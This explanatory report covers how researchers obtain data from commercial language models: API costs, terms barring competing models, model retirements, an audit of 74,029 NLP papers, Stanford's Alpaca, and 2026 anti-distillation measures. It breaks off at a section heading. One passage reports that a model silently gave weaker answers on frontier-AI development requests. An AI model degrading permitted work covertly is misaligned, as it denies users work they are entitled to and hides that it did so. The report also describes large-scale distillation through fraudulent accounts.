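# Unequal access to commercial AI models for generating research data

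## How researchers make data with commercial models, and what access requires

Researchers send requests to commercial large language models (LLMs), which companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run on their own computers, and use the replies as data. The companies set the price, choose who may send requests, and can withdraw a model at any time. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues found in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) that nearly half of the papers published since 2023 in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, use such a model.

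Suppose a team of political scientists has 50,000 social media posts and wants to know which support a new immigration law, which oppose it and which do neither. The team writes a prompt, an instruction that explains the three categories, and has a model use it to classify every post.

A chat seat, a subscription that lets one person use a model through a chat application, is not suitable for this. Pasting in 50,000 posts by hand is impractical, and using a script to do it would conflict with the terms of use of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Those terms forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that chat windows also tend to hide settings that a study should hold constant. One of these is temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words.

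The team needs the API (application programming interface), the paid interface through which a program sends requests to a model and receives its outputs. API access is a separate purchase. A paid plan for Claude, Anthropic's model, does not include it, according to Anthropic's help page *I have a paid Claude subscription*. So a university that buys Claude chat seats for all its staff has not given any of them the means to label these posts.

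Providers bill API use by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. Salgado and colleagues note that the same passage can break into very different numbers of tokens in different languages, so a team that works outside English may pay more for the same study. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of how English speakers use the verb "consider", used the API of OpenAI's GPT-5 to make 143,933 classifications in 58.6 hours for about $104. At that rate, labelling the 50,000 posts would take about 20 hours and cost $36.

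GPT-5 is a proprietary model. Its owner keeps the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does, private, so outsiders can only send it requests on the owner's terms. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, though the developer may still keep the training data secret. The hardware is also an obstacle. Salgado and colleagues estimate that loading alone takes about 8 GB of memory for Qwen-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Larger models need far more. Teams without the machines can buy access through an API from companies that host open-weight models.

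A commercial model's name can refer to more than one version. When Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) wrote *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, the name GPT-4o covered three versions, and the version used by default could change with each release. A snapshot is one dated, fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Michaelov and colleagues report that the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Yet the "consider" study requested its model as "gpt-5", with no date. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026), a test of eight models on assigning codes to multilingual texts, lists one model with a date, as qwen-flash-2025-07-28, and another without, as GPT-5.6 Sol.

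### Four kinds of data generation

Researchers get more than labels from models. They ask for training examples, such as thousands of questions with answers, and use them to train a smaller model. They also ask for simulated human answers, which *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines as data that a researcher can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". And they record the model's behaviour, such as whether it flatters the user, how often it refuses a request, and whether it completes a long task.

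Researchers who use a model to produce labels, training examples or simulated answers may be able to use another tool instead. A label is right or wrong whichever model produced it, and the team can check a sample against labels from human readers. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 19 language models on labelling tasks from social science, using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. Google's proprietary Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median, 0.669. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from the same company, reached 0.611 at about a sixteenth of the price. On 9 of 17 tasks, RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller open model that earlier researchers had trained for each task, outperformed the best of the new models.

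A team that cannot get the best model can still carry out its study, but it has more labelling error to measure and correct. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn that labelling errors carry over into the statistics calculated from the labels and can bias a study's conclusions even when accuracy looks high.

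Simulated answers are judged against what people actually do, so in principle it doesn't matter who owns the model. Anthis and colleagues review results from both proprietary and open-weight models. The proprietary GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects across 70 experiments, after an adjustment for measurement error. Another group trained the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B further on data from 160 experiments, and it outperformed existing models of human cognition. The method is still unreliable. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while the human median was 17.

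Researchers can't substitute another model when the model is what they are studying. A team that asks whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice learns little from running Llama. Dong and colleagues write that for papers that probe newly released systems, the newest model is "not a design ...". Losing access would end the ChatGPT project, while the political scientists would have to look for another tool.

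Proprietary models are also hard to study. Michaelov and colleagues argue that users interact with a product, in which the language model may be combined with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts that outsiders cannot separate from it. The product returns text and at most a few of the probabilities behind it, never the model's internal states. A finding then holds only for the particular runs that produced it, and nobody outside the company can tell which part of the product caused the behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues therefore tell researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible.

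But they allow exceptions that cover much of the research at issue. One recorded output is enough to prove that a system can do something harmful. And anyone who studies the effects of AI on the public should generally study the systems the public uses, and products such as ChatGPT have hundreds of millions of users. An open-weight model is unsuitable for these questions, however well documented it is.

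### The four access conditions

To use a proprietary model, a researcher has to satisfy four conditions:

- price: at the rates that Ibrahim and Zaki measured in September 2026, labelling 50,000 texts would cost between about $6 and $395, depending on the proprietary model;
- place and identity: when OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for its API, it did so for developers in "supported countries" only;
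- approval: OpenAI (2020) at first limited the API to customers and uses that it had approved; and
- permitted use: the agreement that OpenAI makes with business customers bars them, apart from a "Permitted Exception", from using output to develop AI models that compete with its own.

For a labelling job of this size, price is probably the least severe of the four. At Ibrahim and Zaki's rates, hosted open-weight models would label the same 50,000 texts for $2 to $25, and designing requests carefully lowers the cost of using any model. Researchers usually send one text and one question per request, so coding 100,000 tweets on four questions takes 400,000 requests, each repeating the instructions. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) put 25 tweets and all four questions into each request, which cuts the number of requests to 4,000 and the estimated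 cost from $337 to under $50. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with as many as 100 tweets per request.

Larger studies cost more. The main benchmark in *Right Domain, Wrong Code* took 600,000 evaluations, enough to make price and speed "part of the research design". Labelling several million texts with the leading models costs five to six figures, which Ibrahim and Zaki consider beyond most research budgets.

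A grant can cover the price of using a commercial model, but it does not help a laboratory in a country that the provider does not serve or a project that the provider's terms forbid.

### What it takes to run a study again

Reproduction means running a published experiment again, with the same materials and model, to see whether the result returns. Dong and colleagues use the word in this narrow sense and leave aside whether the original claim is true, which a study with another model might also help to settle. A second team that wanted to rerun the labelling of the 50,000 posts would need:

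- the same version of the model, still in service;
- the posts, the exact prompt and the settings;
- the money to pay for every request again; and
- the provider's permission, for its own location and its own purpose.

No author can supply the model version itself. A provider first announces that it will retire a version (deprecation) and later switches it off (shutdown). Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 from the prime number test are already unavailable.

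Researchers control their prompts and settings, but they have to report details that might seem minor. According to Fang and colleagues, small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter the labels. The number of texts per request can also affect them. In the test by Pipal and colleagues, two OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points of accuracy once a request held 250 tweets or more. A temperature of zero makes outputs as consistent as they can be, but many commercial APIs do not guarantee identical answers even then, and those two OpenAI models did not allow the setting at all. Salgado and colleagues therefore advise researchers to archive every output with its prompt and settings. An archive lets others check the analysis, but it cannot show whether the model would give the same labels again.

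An open-weight model removes the worst of these difficulties. The first team can keep a copy of the weights and, if the licence allows, share it with the second. No company can switch off that copy, though the second team still needs hardware to run it.

### GPT-3 and the start of API-only access

Until 2020, the large AI companies often let outsiders download their language models, which could run on a single machine with one graphics processor. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, was far too large to run on such a machine. On June 11, 2020, OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3 as a private beta that was to be free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

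OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The revenue would pay for research. Few organisations had the expertise or the money to run a model that large. A company that serves a model itself can cut off people who misuse it, which is impossible once they have downloaded a copy.

Academics could apply to a separate access programme. By September 2020 OpenAI had reported tens of thousands of applicants and said that it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". OpenAI, which owned the model, gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so researchers with other questions about GPT-3 had to wait.

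Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected that same year in The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*. Riedl argued that OpenAI would become a gatekeeper that could turn off access at will and set prices academics might not be able to afford. Universities could no longer compete on model size, which put some research goals out of reach for anyone not collaborating with a large technology firm.

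The waiting list ended on November 18, 2021, which let more people use the models but did not let them see any more of how the models worked. In May 2022, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) at Meta complained that the few large models available through APIs came without their full weights, "making them difficult to study". Their paper, *OPT*, introduced Meta's own series of models for researchers, the largest of them comparable to GPT-3. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a report based on interviews with AI researchers and a survey of their papers, later found that some had dropped whole lines of work because they lacked a suitable model. The dropped work included attempts to understand behaviour that only the most capable systems show.

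## An audit of 74,029 papers: who uses which models

The ACL Anthology holds natural language processing's conference, journal and workshop papers in one open archive, so researchers can check which models the whole field uses. Dong and colleagues downloaded every paper in the archive from 2018 to June 24, 2026, and discarded 196 without readable text, which left 74,029. Of these, 42,019 appeared in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

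Dong and colleagues gave each paper, without its bibliography, to Gemma 4 31B, which they ran on their own hardware. They prompted it to list every model that the paper's authors had run, with a short quotation as evidence, and to leave out models that were only cited. This produced 689,588 mentions, which they sorted into types. The three types relevant here are closed LLMs from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic; open-weight LLMs such as Meta's Llama; and older pretrained models, of which Google's BERT (2018) is the best known. The older models are also free to download and are small by today's standards.

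Dong and colleagues checked Gemma's lists for 100 papers against the papers themselves. Of the 425 models listed, 94.6% were correct, but the check did not measure how many models Gemma missed. A second extraction of all the papers, with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the first in 96.7% of cases. This is reassuring, although two language models can miss the same thing.

A paper counts as using a type of model if its authors ran at least one model of that type. A paper with ten requests to GPT-4 therefore counts the same as one with a million.

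### OpenAI in 95% of the papers with closed models

The audit found 20,575 papers that use a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Almost all of them date from 2023 or later, and they make up 47.8% of the papers the field published in those years. OpenAI's models appear in 19,619 of them, or 95%. Google's appear in 4,793 and Anthropic's in 3,383, while models from all other commercial providers combined appear in 1,716. GPT-4 and GPT-4o each appear in about 6,500 papers.

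Dong and colleagues argue that much of what the field knows about language models is knowledge about one company's product. If a hundred papers report that language models refuse a certain kind of question, but every team tested GPT-4, the papers may have measured only OpenAI's safety filter. The same problem applies to findings about models' cultural leanings and about how they split different languages into tokens. Relying on one company is also a practical danger, because a change in OpenAI's prices or terms affects a large part of the field at once.

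The 95% figure overstates the problem because it counts any use of an OpenAI model, even alongside other models. Open-weight LLMs are more common than closed ones, appearing in 53.6% of papers since 2023. At the field's three main conferences in 2026, 65% of papers used a closed model and 88% used an open-weight LLM, so at least 53% used both. In many of those, a reader can check whether a result holds outside OpenAI's products.

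The papers most exposed to the problem are those that rely on GPT alone. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, examined 157,446 papers across all the sciences, from January 2023 to June 2026, that used an LLM as a research tool or studied one. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's proprietary GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Single-family papers also fell from 55.1% of the total to 35.7%. Multiplying these shares shows that papers relying on GPT alone fell from about 45% of the total to about 16%. Dong and colleagues pooled nine years of papers, so their 95% does not show this decline.

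Much of the lost share went to Qwen, Alibaba's mostly open-weight family, which 22.0% of single-family papers used in 2026. Dunivin doubts that researchers switched because they had come to favor open science. After adjusting for research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For open-weight models from elsewhere, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%, respectively, so the Chinese institutions showed no general preference for openness. Research on language models may come to depend on two companies instead of one, though Alibaba cannot cut off access to Qwen models that researchers have already downloaded.

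Natural language processing also depends on closed models far more than most of science does. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a survey of half a million papers from all disciplines, found that scientists mostly use open-weight models and use image models more than any other kind. In 2024, the average model that developers built was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted. OpenAI's prices matter little to a biologist who classifies microscope images with a downloaded model.

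### How many of the experiments can still run

Dong and colleagues matched the closed models with the dates that providers publish for deprecation and shutdown. On June 24, 2026, the position was as follows:

- 14,723 papers, or 71.6% of those with closed models, used at least one deprecated version;
- 7,067 papers, or 34.3%, used at least one version that its provider had already shut down; and
- 1,348 papers had no surviving closed model at all.

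Deprecated models can still be used, so the experiments in the 71.6% of papers could still be rerun. In many of the 7,067 papers, only part of the work could not be reproduced, such as one column in a table comparing five models. For the 1,348 papers, nobody could rerun any of the closed-model experiments through an official interface.

The number of papers with a deprecated model nearly tripled between late 2025 and the middle of 2026. One announcement probably accounts for much of the jump. On April 22, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire the standard version of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the main remaining version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first snapshot of GPT-4o. All were to close on October 23. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, an article on the Brazilian technology site BIT magazine, that OpenAI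 had switched off the old GPT-4 and o1 versions.

So the audit's shutdown figure is already too low. Every version that Dong and colleagues list as deprecated by June had a shutdown date no later than December 11, 2026, when the first GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down. If all three companies keep to their dates, 71.6% of papers will by then have at least one model that no longer runs. The last two snapshots of GPT-4o follow on January 14, 2027, according to OpenAI. After that, neither of the two models that the field has used most will be available through the standard API. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by contacting its sales team, but that is unlikely to help a doctoral student who wants to check a result.

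These counts rest on the assumption that providers usually retire a model line together. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models give an exact snapshot, so where a paper named just "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues applied the retirement dates of the whole family. This can introduce errors. In June 2026, the first GPT-4o snapshot was deprecated but the two later ones were not, so a paper that names only "GPT-4o" may or may not have used a deprecated model. Another 28% of mentions, such as plain "ChatGPT", matched no dated version. Dong and colleagues therefore call their results lower bounds, which is fair for the unmatched names but less certain for the family names. They propose a reporting checklist that would have authors state the exact version.

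Researchers move on from models quickly, which gives providers some reason to retire old ones. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. Each later release year came with a 23% shorter lifespan, defined as the time a model's use stays above half its peak. Release year mattered more to lifespan than whether a model was open or closed, so researchers also move on from open-weight models, even though no shutdown forces them to.

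### Concentration among institutions

To measure how unevenly institutions use each type of model, Dong and colleagues calculated the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. If four universities publish 12 papers with closed models between them, and each publishes three, the index is 0. If they publish six, three, two and one, it is 0.33. If one university publishes all 12, it is 0.75, the maximum for four institutions. With thousands of institutions, the maximum is close to 1.

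In symbols, if university *i* has *x*ᵢ papers, there are *n* universities and the mean is *x̄*, the index is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

In the uneven case, the differences within the six pairs of universities add up to 16. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 32, and divides by 2 × 16 × 3 = 96.

The figure for closed models was 0.98 in 2021, when OpenAI kept its waiting list until November. By 2026 it had fallen to about 0.82, as had the figure for open-weight models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters were still at 0.90. The older pretrained models have stayed near 0.81 since 2018.

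Use of closed models, with an index of 0.82, is only slightly more concentrated than use of BERT, an older model that anyone can download for free. Most of this concentration therefore probably arises because a few large institutions publish many papers of every kind, while thousands publish one or two.

The higher figure for very large open-weight models is harder to interpret because the calculation includes every institution that published anything that year, even those that never used that type of model. If 10 institutions out of 100 each publish one paper with a very large model and the other 90 publish none, the index is 0.90, even though the 10 users are equal. A rarely used type of model therefore gets a high index whether the other institutions could not afford it or had no use for it.

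Cost probably plays a part. Among open-weight mentions with a known size, 44% are of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and running much larger models takes more memory than many groups have. The Gini index alone cannot establish that cost is a factor. This also applies to the index of 0.98 for closed models in 2021, since few papers used them that year.

### National wealth and the use of paid models

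If paid APIs shut out poorer researchers, papers from poorer countries should use closed models less often. Dong and colleagues tested this by running a regression for each year, which fits a line through data points, one per country. They compared the share of a country's papers that used a type of model with that country's GDP per capita, adjusted for price levels. They left out countries with fewer than ten papers.

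In 2024, closed models tended to appear in a larger share of papers from richer countries. According to the fitted line, a country whose share was ten percentage points higher than another's (40% rather than 30%, for example) had 26.5% higher income per person on average.

| Papers that used | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed LLMs | +21.0% | +26.5%* | +14.2% |
| open-weight LLMs | +33.2%* | +20.4%* | +31.6%* |
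| older pretrained models | +2.1% | −8.8% | −26.1%* |

An asterisk marks a result that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Dong and colleagues conclude that closed-model use correlates least with wealth. They suggest this is because a paid API needs no investment in local hardware, so a group that can't afford a server can still pay a few dollars for requests.

The explanation is plausible because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, companies design closed models to be easy to use and often offer free or cheap versions. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that API fees can constrain groups with small budgets, but adds that many academic groups may be unable to get the graphics processors needed to run open models. For a poor laboratory, then, the fee may be the smaller obstacle.

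But the table supports the conclusion only for 2025. In 2024 closed models had the strongest link with wealth of the three types, and in 2023 the older models had the weakest. Even in 2025, the uncertainty ranges for closed models (−1.8% to +32.9%) and open-weight models (+17.1% to +47.9%) overlap widely. Richer countries tended to use closed models more in every year, though only the 2024 result is statistically distinguishable from zero.

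The audit did not separate teams that ran open-weight models on their own machines from teams that paid a hosting company for access, so the open-weight results do not show that hardware is the obstacle.

Closed-model use does not consistently follow income across individual countries either. Closed models appear in 56.4% of papers from the United States and 55.5% of those from China, but in only 24.9% from France, which is below India's 32.2% and Vietnam's 42.6%. Of the 20 countries and regions with the most papers, only Japan, Switzerland, Taiwan and Brazil used closed models more than open-weight ones. Of these four, only Brazil fits the idea that poorer countries pay for access to models they cannot run themselves. Researchers in Bangladesh seem to have stayed with the older models more than they have turned to paid APIs, as 80.3% of papers there still used the older models, while 31.4%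 used an open-weight LLM and 23.7% a closed one.

Evidence from outside natural language processing also supports the argument about hardware. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 papers from across science that cite an AI model. Among papers from the Global South that actually used or adapted a model, the share relying on one available only through an API rose from 0.4% in 2018–2022 to 10.0% in 2023–2025. That was the highest share of any group of countries, and China's was the lowest, at 3.0%. They conclude that poorer countries are catching up in their use of AI while losing control over it. The groups least able to afford their own machines are coming to depend most on models they cannot inspect or keep.

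The difference is smaller than it appears, since about 8% of all papers that used or adapted a model in the later period worked with one whose weights were not public. Country data were also missing for 47% of the computer science papers. The definition of the Global South covers economies outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so it would include Singapore.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. A well-funded laboratory that compares GPT-4o with four versions of Llama adds to its country's closed-model share in the audit by Dong and colleagues, but it does not depend on OpenAI the way a laboratory with only an API key does. Wealth may give laboratories a choice between open and closed models more than it gives them access to either.

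Paid APIs can therefore be the cheapest way to use AI models for small studies, so they do not always exclude poorer researchers. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about AI tools in general: free or cheap ones may give poorer institutions abilities that only elite laboratories used to have, even as proprietary models create new barriers. They add that many researchers lack reliable electricity or internet access, and that most systems work best in English.

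The audit does not show that APIs have made access equal, because it covers only research that was published. A group in Nairobi that dropped a study it could not pay for would not appear in the data. Dong and colleagues also found that richer countries publish far more in the field. In 2025, a country with ten times as many papers as another had, on average, a GDP per capita 76.4% higher. That analysis covered 109 countries, but only 59 had enough papers to be included in the comparison of model use. Exclusion could be worst in the 50 that were left out.

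Counting each paper once also leaves out how much its authors could spend. Labelling 500 sentences with GPT-4o mini and testing every leading model on thousands of long tasks both count as closed-model use. Two countries could have the same share of papers using closed models even if researchers in one could afford only the first kind of study.

Cross-border collaboration can also make a country appear to have access that its researchers would lose without their foreign partners. Dong and colleagues divide the credit for a paper equally among its authors, and 58% of papers have authors from more than one institution. If three authors work in Dhaka and one in Boston, Bangladesh receives three quarters of the credit for using a closed model, even if the Boston laboratory paid the whole bill.

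Even a strong correlation would not show that income determines which models people use. Researchers in rich and poor countries may also differ in the topics and languages they study and in where they publish. Closed models are more common at the main conferences (58% of papers since 2023) than in the field's two leading journals (39% and 45%). Dong and colleagues say their results hold after they control for factors such as team size, but they make no claim about causes. They suggest that future work examine papers' acknowledgements, where authors often name the grants and company credits that paid for their models.

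## Stanford's Alpaca dataset: cheap to generate, restricted in use

Researchers who can afford a model's outputs may still be restricted in how they use them. In March 2023, a group at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 training examples for less than $500, and trained its own model, Alpaca, on them. The group limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because of OpenAI's terms of use.

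### How the examples were made

By early 2023, companies were selling models that carry out instructions, such as "summarise this article", instead of just continuing a text. According to *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), academics had trouble studying such models because nothing they could easily get came close to OpenAI's text-davinci-003. To build a comparable model, they needed a strong language model, such as Meta's newly released LLaMA, and a large set of instructions with good answers.

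For the second they turned to *Self-Instruct* (2022), which describes how a model can expand a small set of human-written tasks into a large one. The 175 starting tasks, called seeds, include 25 classification tasks and 150 of other kinds. They give the model a variety of tasks to imitate and show it what a correct solution looks like. The method then runs in a loop:

1. A program picks a few tasks from the collection and puts them into a prompt as examples.
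2. The model writes new tasks of the same kind.
3. The model answers the tasks it has written.
4. The program discards new tasks that are too similar to existing ones, adds the rest to the collection and starts again.

Taori and colleagues simplified the procedure, used the seeds as the examples and had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 different instructions and their answers, at about one cent per pair. Around 40% of the items also have an input, such as an article to summarise, according to Stanford's description of the data.

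Training the smallest LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues called this small test preliminary. They also found Alpaca made up facts more readily than text-davinci-003 did. Alpaca had picked up some of its style from OpenAI's model, giving short answers because text-davinci-003 did.

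### The restriction to academic research

Taori and colleagues published the data and the training recipe but prohibited commercial use of Alpaca. They gave three reasons: Meta's licence for LLaMA was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures.

Meta's licence alone would have kept the Alpaca model out of commercial products, but it did not cover the 52,000 examples. A team that used the examples to train a different model would have avoided Meta's restriction but still faced the doubt about OpenAI's clause.

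Banning commercial use doesn't fully settle that doubt either. OpenAI's clause restricts competition, and a free academic model can compete with a paid one. Alpaca was designed to behave like text-davinci-003 and nearly matched it in Stanford's own test.

Researchers can avoid using OpenAI's models by generating the data with an open-weight model, but this can be slow. *REFINE-AF* (2025) started from the same 175 seeds and used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a dataset the size of Alpaca's would take more than two months.

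### What the companies' terms now allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still forbid customers to develop competing models. OpenAI has separate terms for individual chat seats and the API, and the current versions of both took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to chat seats outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid people to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, has since recorded a change to the API agreement's heading that did not affect its scope.

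The "Permitted Exception" to the API agreement's ban probably resembles one in OpenAI's *Business terms*, an earlier version of the agreement. Those terms let customers train classifiers and embedding models, which turn texts into numbers for searching and sorting, as long as they did not distribute the models to third parties.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms have been in force since June 17, 2025, according to ConductAtlas. They forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Educational customers get no general exemption. Anthropic's *K12 terms* for schools repeat this clause, and OpenAI's *Education terms* also contain its ban.

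A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". ConductAtlas still listed this ban in May 2026, and the change it detected on August 27, 2026 was only an announcement of a new Gemini model.

The quoted clauses do not define competing. GPT, Claude and Gemini can classify, translate and answer questions, so on a broad reading almost any language model competes with them. OpenAI restricts what people do with the output, while Anthropic and Google restrict what people use the service for. Suppose a team collects answers for a study of grammar and only later decides to train a chat model on them. This would break OpenAI's rule if the answers came from GPT, but if they came from Claude, the team could argue that it had not used the service to develop a chat model.

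OpenAI and Anthropic generally let customers publish outputs, and both assign to the customer whatever rights they have in them. Under OpenAI's API agreement, as ConductAtlas captured it on August 19, 2026, the customer "owns all Output". ChatGPT users must not present output as human-written, so anyone who publishes simulated survey answers from ChatGPT has to label them as simulated.

Google is stricter about some models it previews on its cloud platform. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (April 2026 version) forbid customers to "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without Google's permission. Google exempted a list of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who tests a preview model not on the list may be unable to archive its answers publicly.

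Like OpenAI, Anthropic restricts automated collection through a chat plan, and it tightened its rules on February 18, 2026. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* quotes a ban on using the login credentials of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans "in any other product, tool, or service". The ban would cover a research script that signs in with one of these plans. Google's Gemini API terms exclude consumer use, so they do not establish what someone with a Gemini chat plan may automate.

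### One dataset, four uses

Suppose a team pays for 50,000 questions about immigration law through an API, each with an answer and a topic label written by the model. On the wording above, its options would be roughly these:

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| analysing the answers for errors | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| releasing the items as a benchmark | allowed, but others' later use is unclear | allowed, but others' later use is unclear | allowed, except for restricted previews |
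| training a small topic classifier | probably allowed if kept private | unclear | unclear |
| training a general chat model | forbidden | forbidden without approval | forbidden |

The benchmark is hard to judge because the team only wants to test models, but anyone can train on the items once they are public. According to the wording reproduced by ConductAtlas, Anthropic also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competing product. A university that publishes a test set for general use probably isn't doing that. Anthropic would have a stronger case if the university advertised the same file as training data for chat models.

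A classifier that sorts questions into "asylum", "work permits" and "family visas" hardly competes with GPT. But publishing it with the paper, as many journals and conferences encourage, would have put it outside OpenAI's earlier exception, which covered only classifiers that the customer did not distribute. The team could argue that such a narrow tool does not compete and therefore needs no exception.

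The chat model is in the same position as Alpaca. A team can make a complaint less likely by calling it a research model and banning commercial use, as Taori and colleagues did, but doing so does not give the team permission.

### The measures of 2026

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". The announcement was directed at rivals that do it without permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is more than 300 times the number of examples in the Alpaca dataset.

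Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, which it said were among the routes most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. Genuine academics therefore have to provide more proof before they get access.

Researchers' requests can also look like distillation. Anthropic lists very high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as signs of it, and a team that labels 50,000 posts with the same instructions shows both. But the team works openly from one account, while Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts, so a good detection system should be able to tell the difference.

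In June, the documentation of Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would become less helpful, without notifying the user, when a request concerned the development of leading language models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounted on a blog that Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible after an outcry and a report in WIRED. Flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower and quicker to release. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal entirely. Visibility matters a great deal for research data because a team can exclude or report answers that it knows came from another model, but it can't correct for weakened answers that it can't identify.

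The measures that most clearly affect experiments concern reasoning text, the steps a model writes before its final answer. Claude's API returns this text only in encrypted form. To continue a conversation, a user sends the encrypted text back with the earlier messages so that the model can use its previous reasoning. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether those earlier messages have been changed. If they have, it returns an error or, if the user chooses, removes the reasoning.

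Anthropic acknowledges that altering them has legitimate uses. A researcher might replace one search result partway through a task to see whether the model's later decisions change. The new rule requires the researcher to remove the model's reasoning as well, so the experiment changes two things at once.

Established laboratories have an advantage on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, where the check applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. A group with an older account can run this experiment as designed on these models, but a doctoral student who opened an account in September cannot. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to everyone.

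Several of the newer models also accept reasoning text only from the account that created it or from a linked one. If a second university continues a conversation that the first has archived, the API drops the reasoning without an error message. The second university's rerun may then differ from the original even with the same model, settings and visible messages. Anthropic says one reason for the restriction is that a shared transcript could otherwise expose private information in the reasoning.

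On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. The system that blocks attempts to extract reasoning has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and Anthropic has charged for requests the system blocks since September 24.

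If 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked, a job of 50,000 requests would lose 50. Losing so few would be trivial, but the gaps might not be random. If the system tends to mistakenly treat requests for detailed explanations as attempts to extract reasoning, a study of how models explain themselves could lose far more of its data than a study that asks for one-word labels.

Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, cites a report by The Information that Google is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Google had not commented publicly.

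The documented effects on academics are stricter checks and disrupted experiments. 许 does not break down the banned accounts by type of user, so the figure does not show how many belonged to researchers.

### Whether distillation justifies the restrictions

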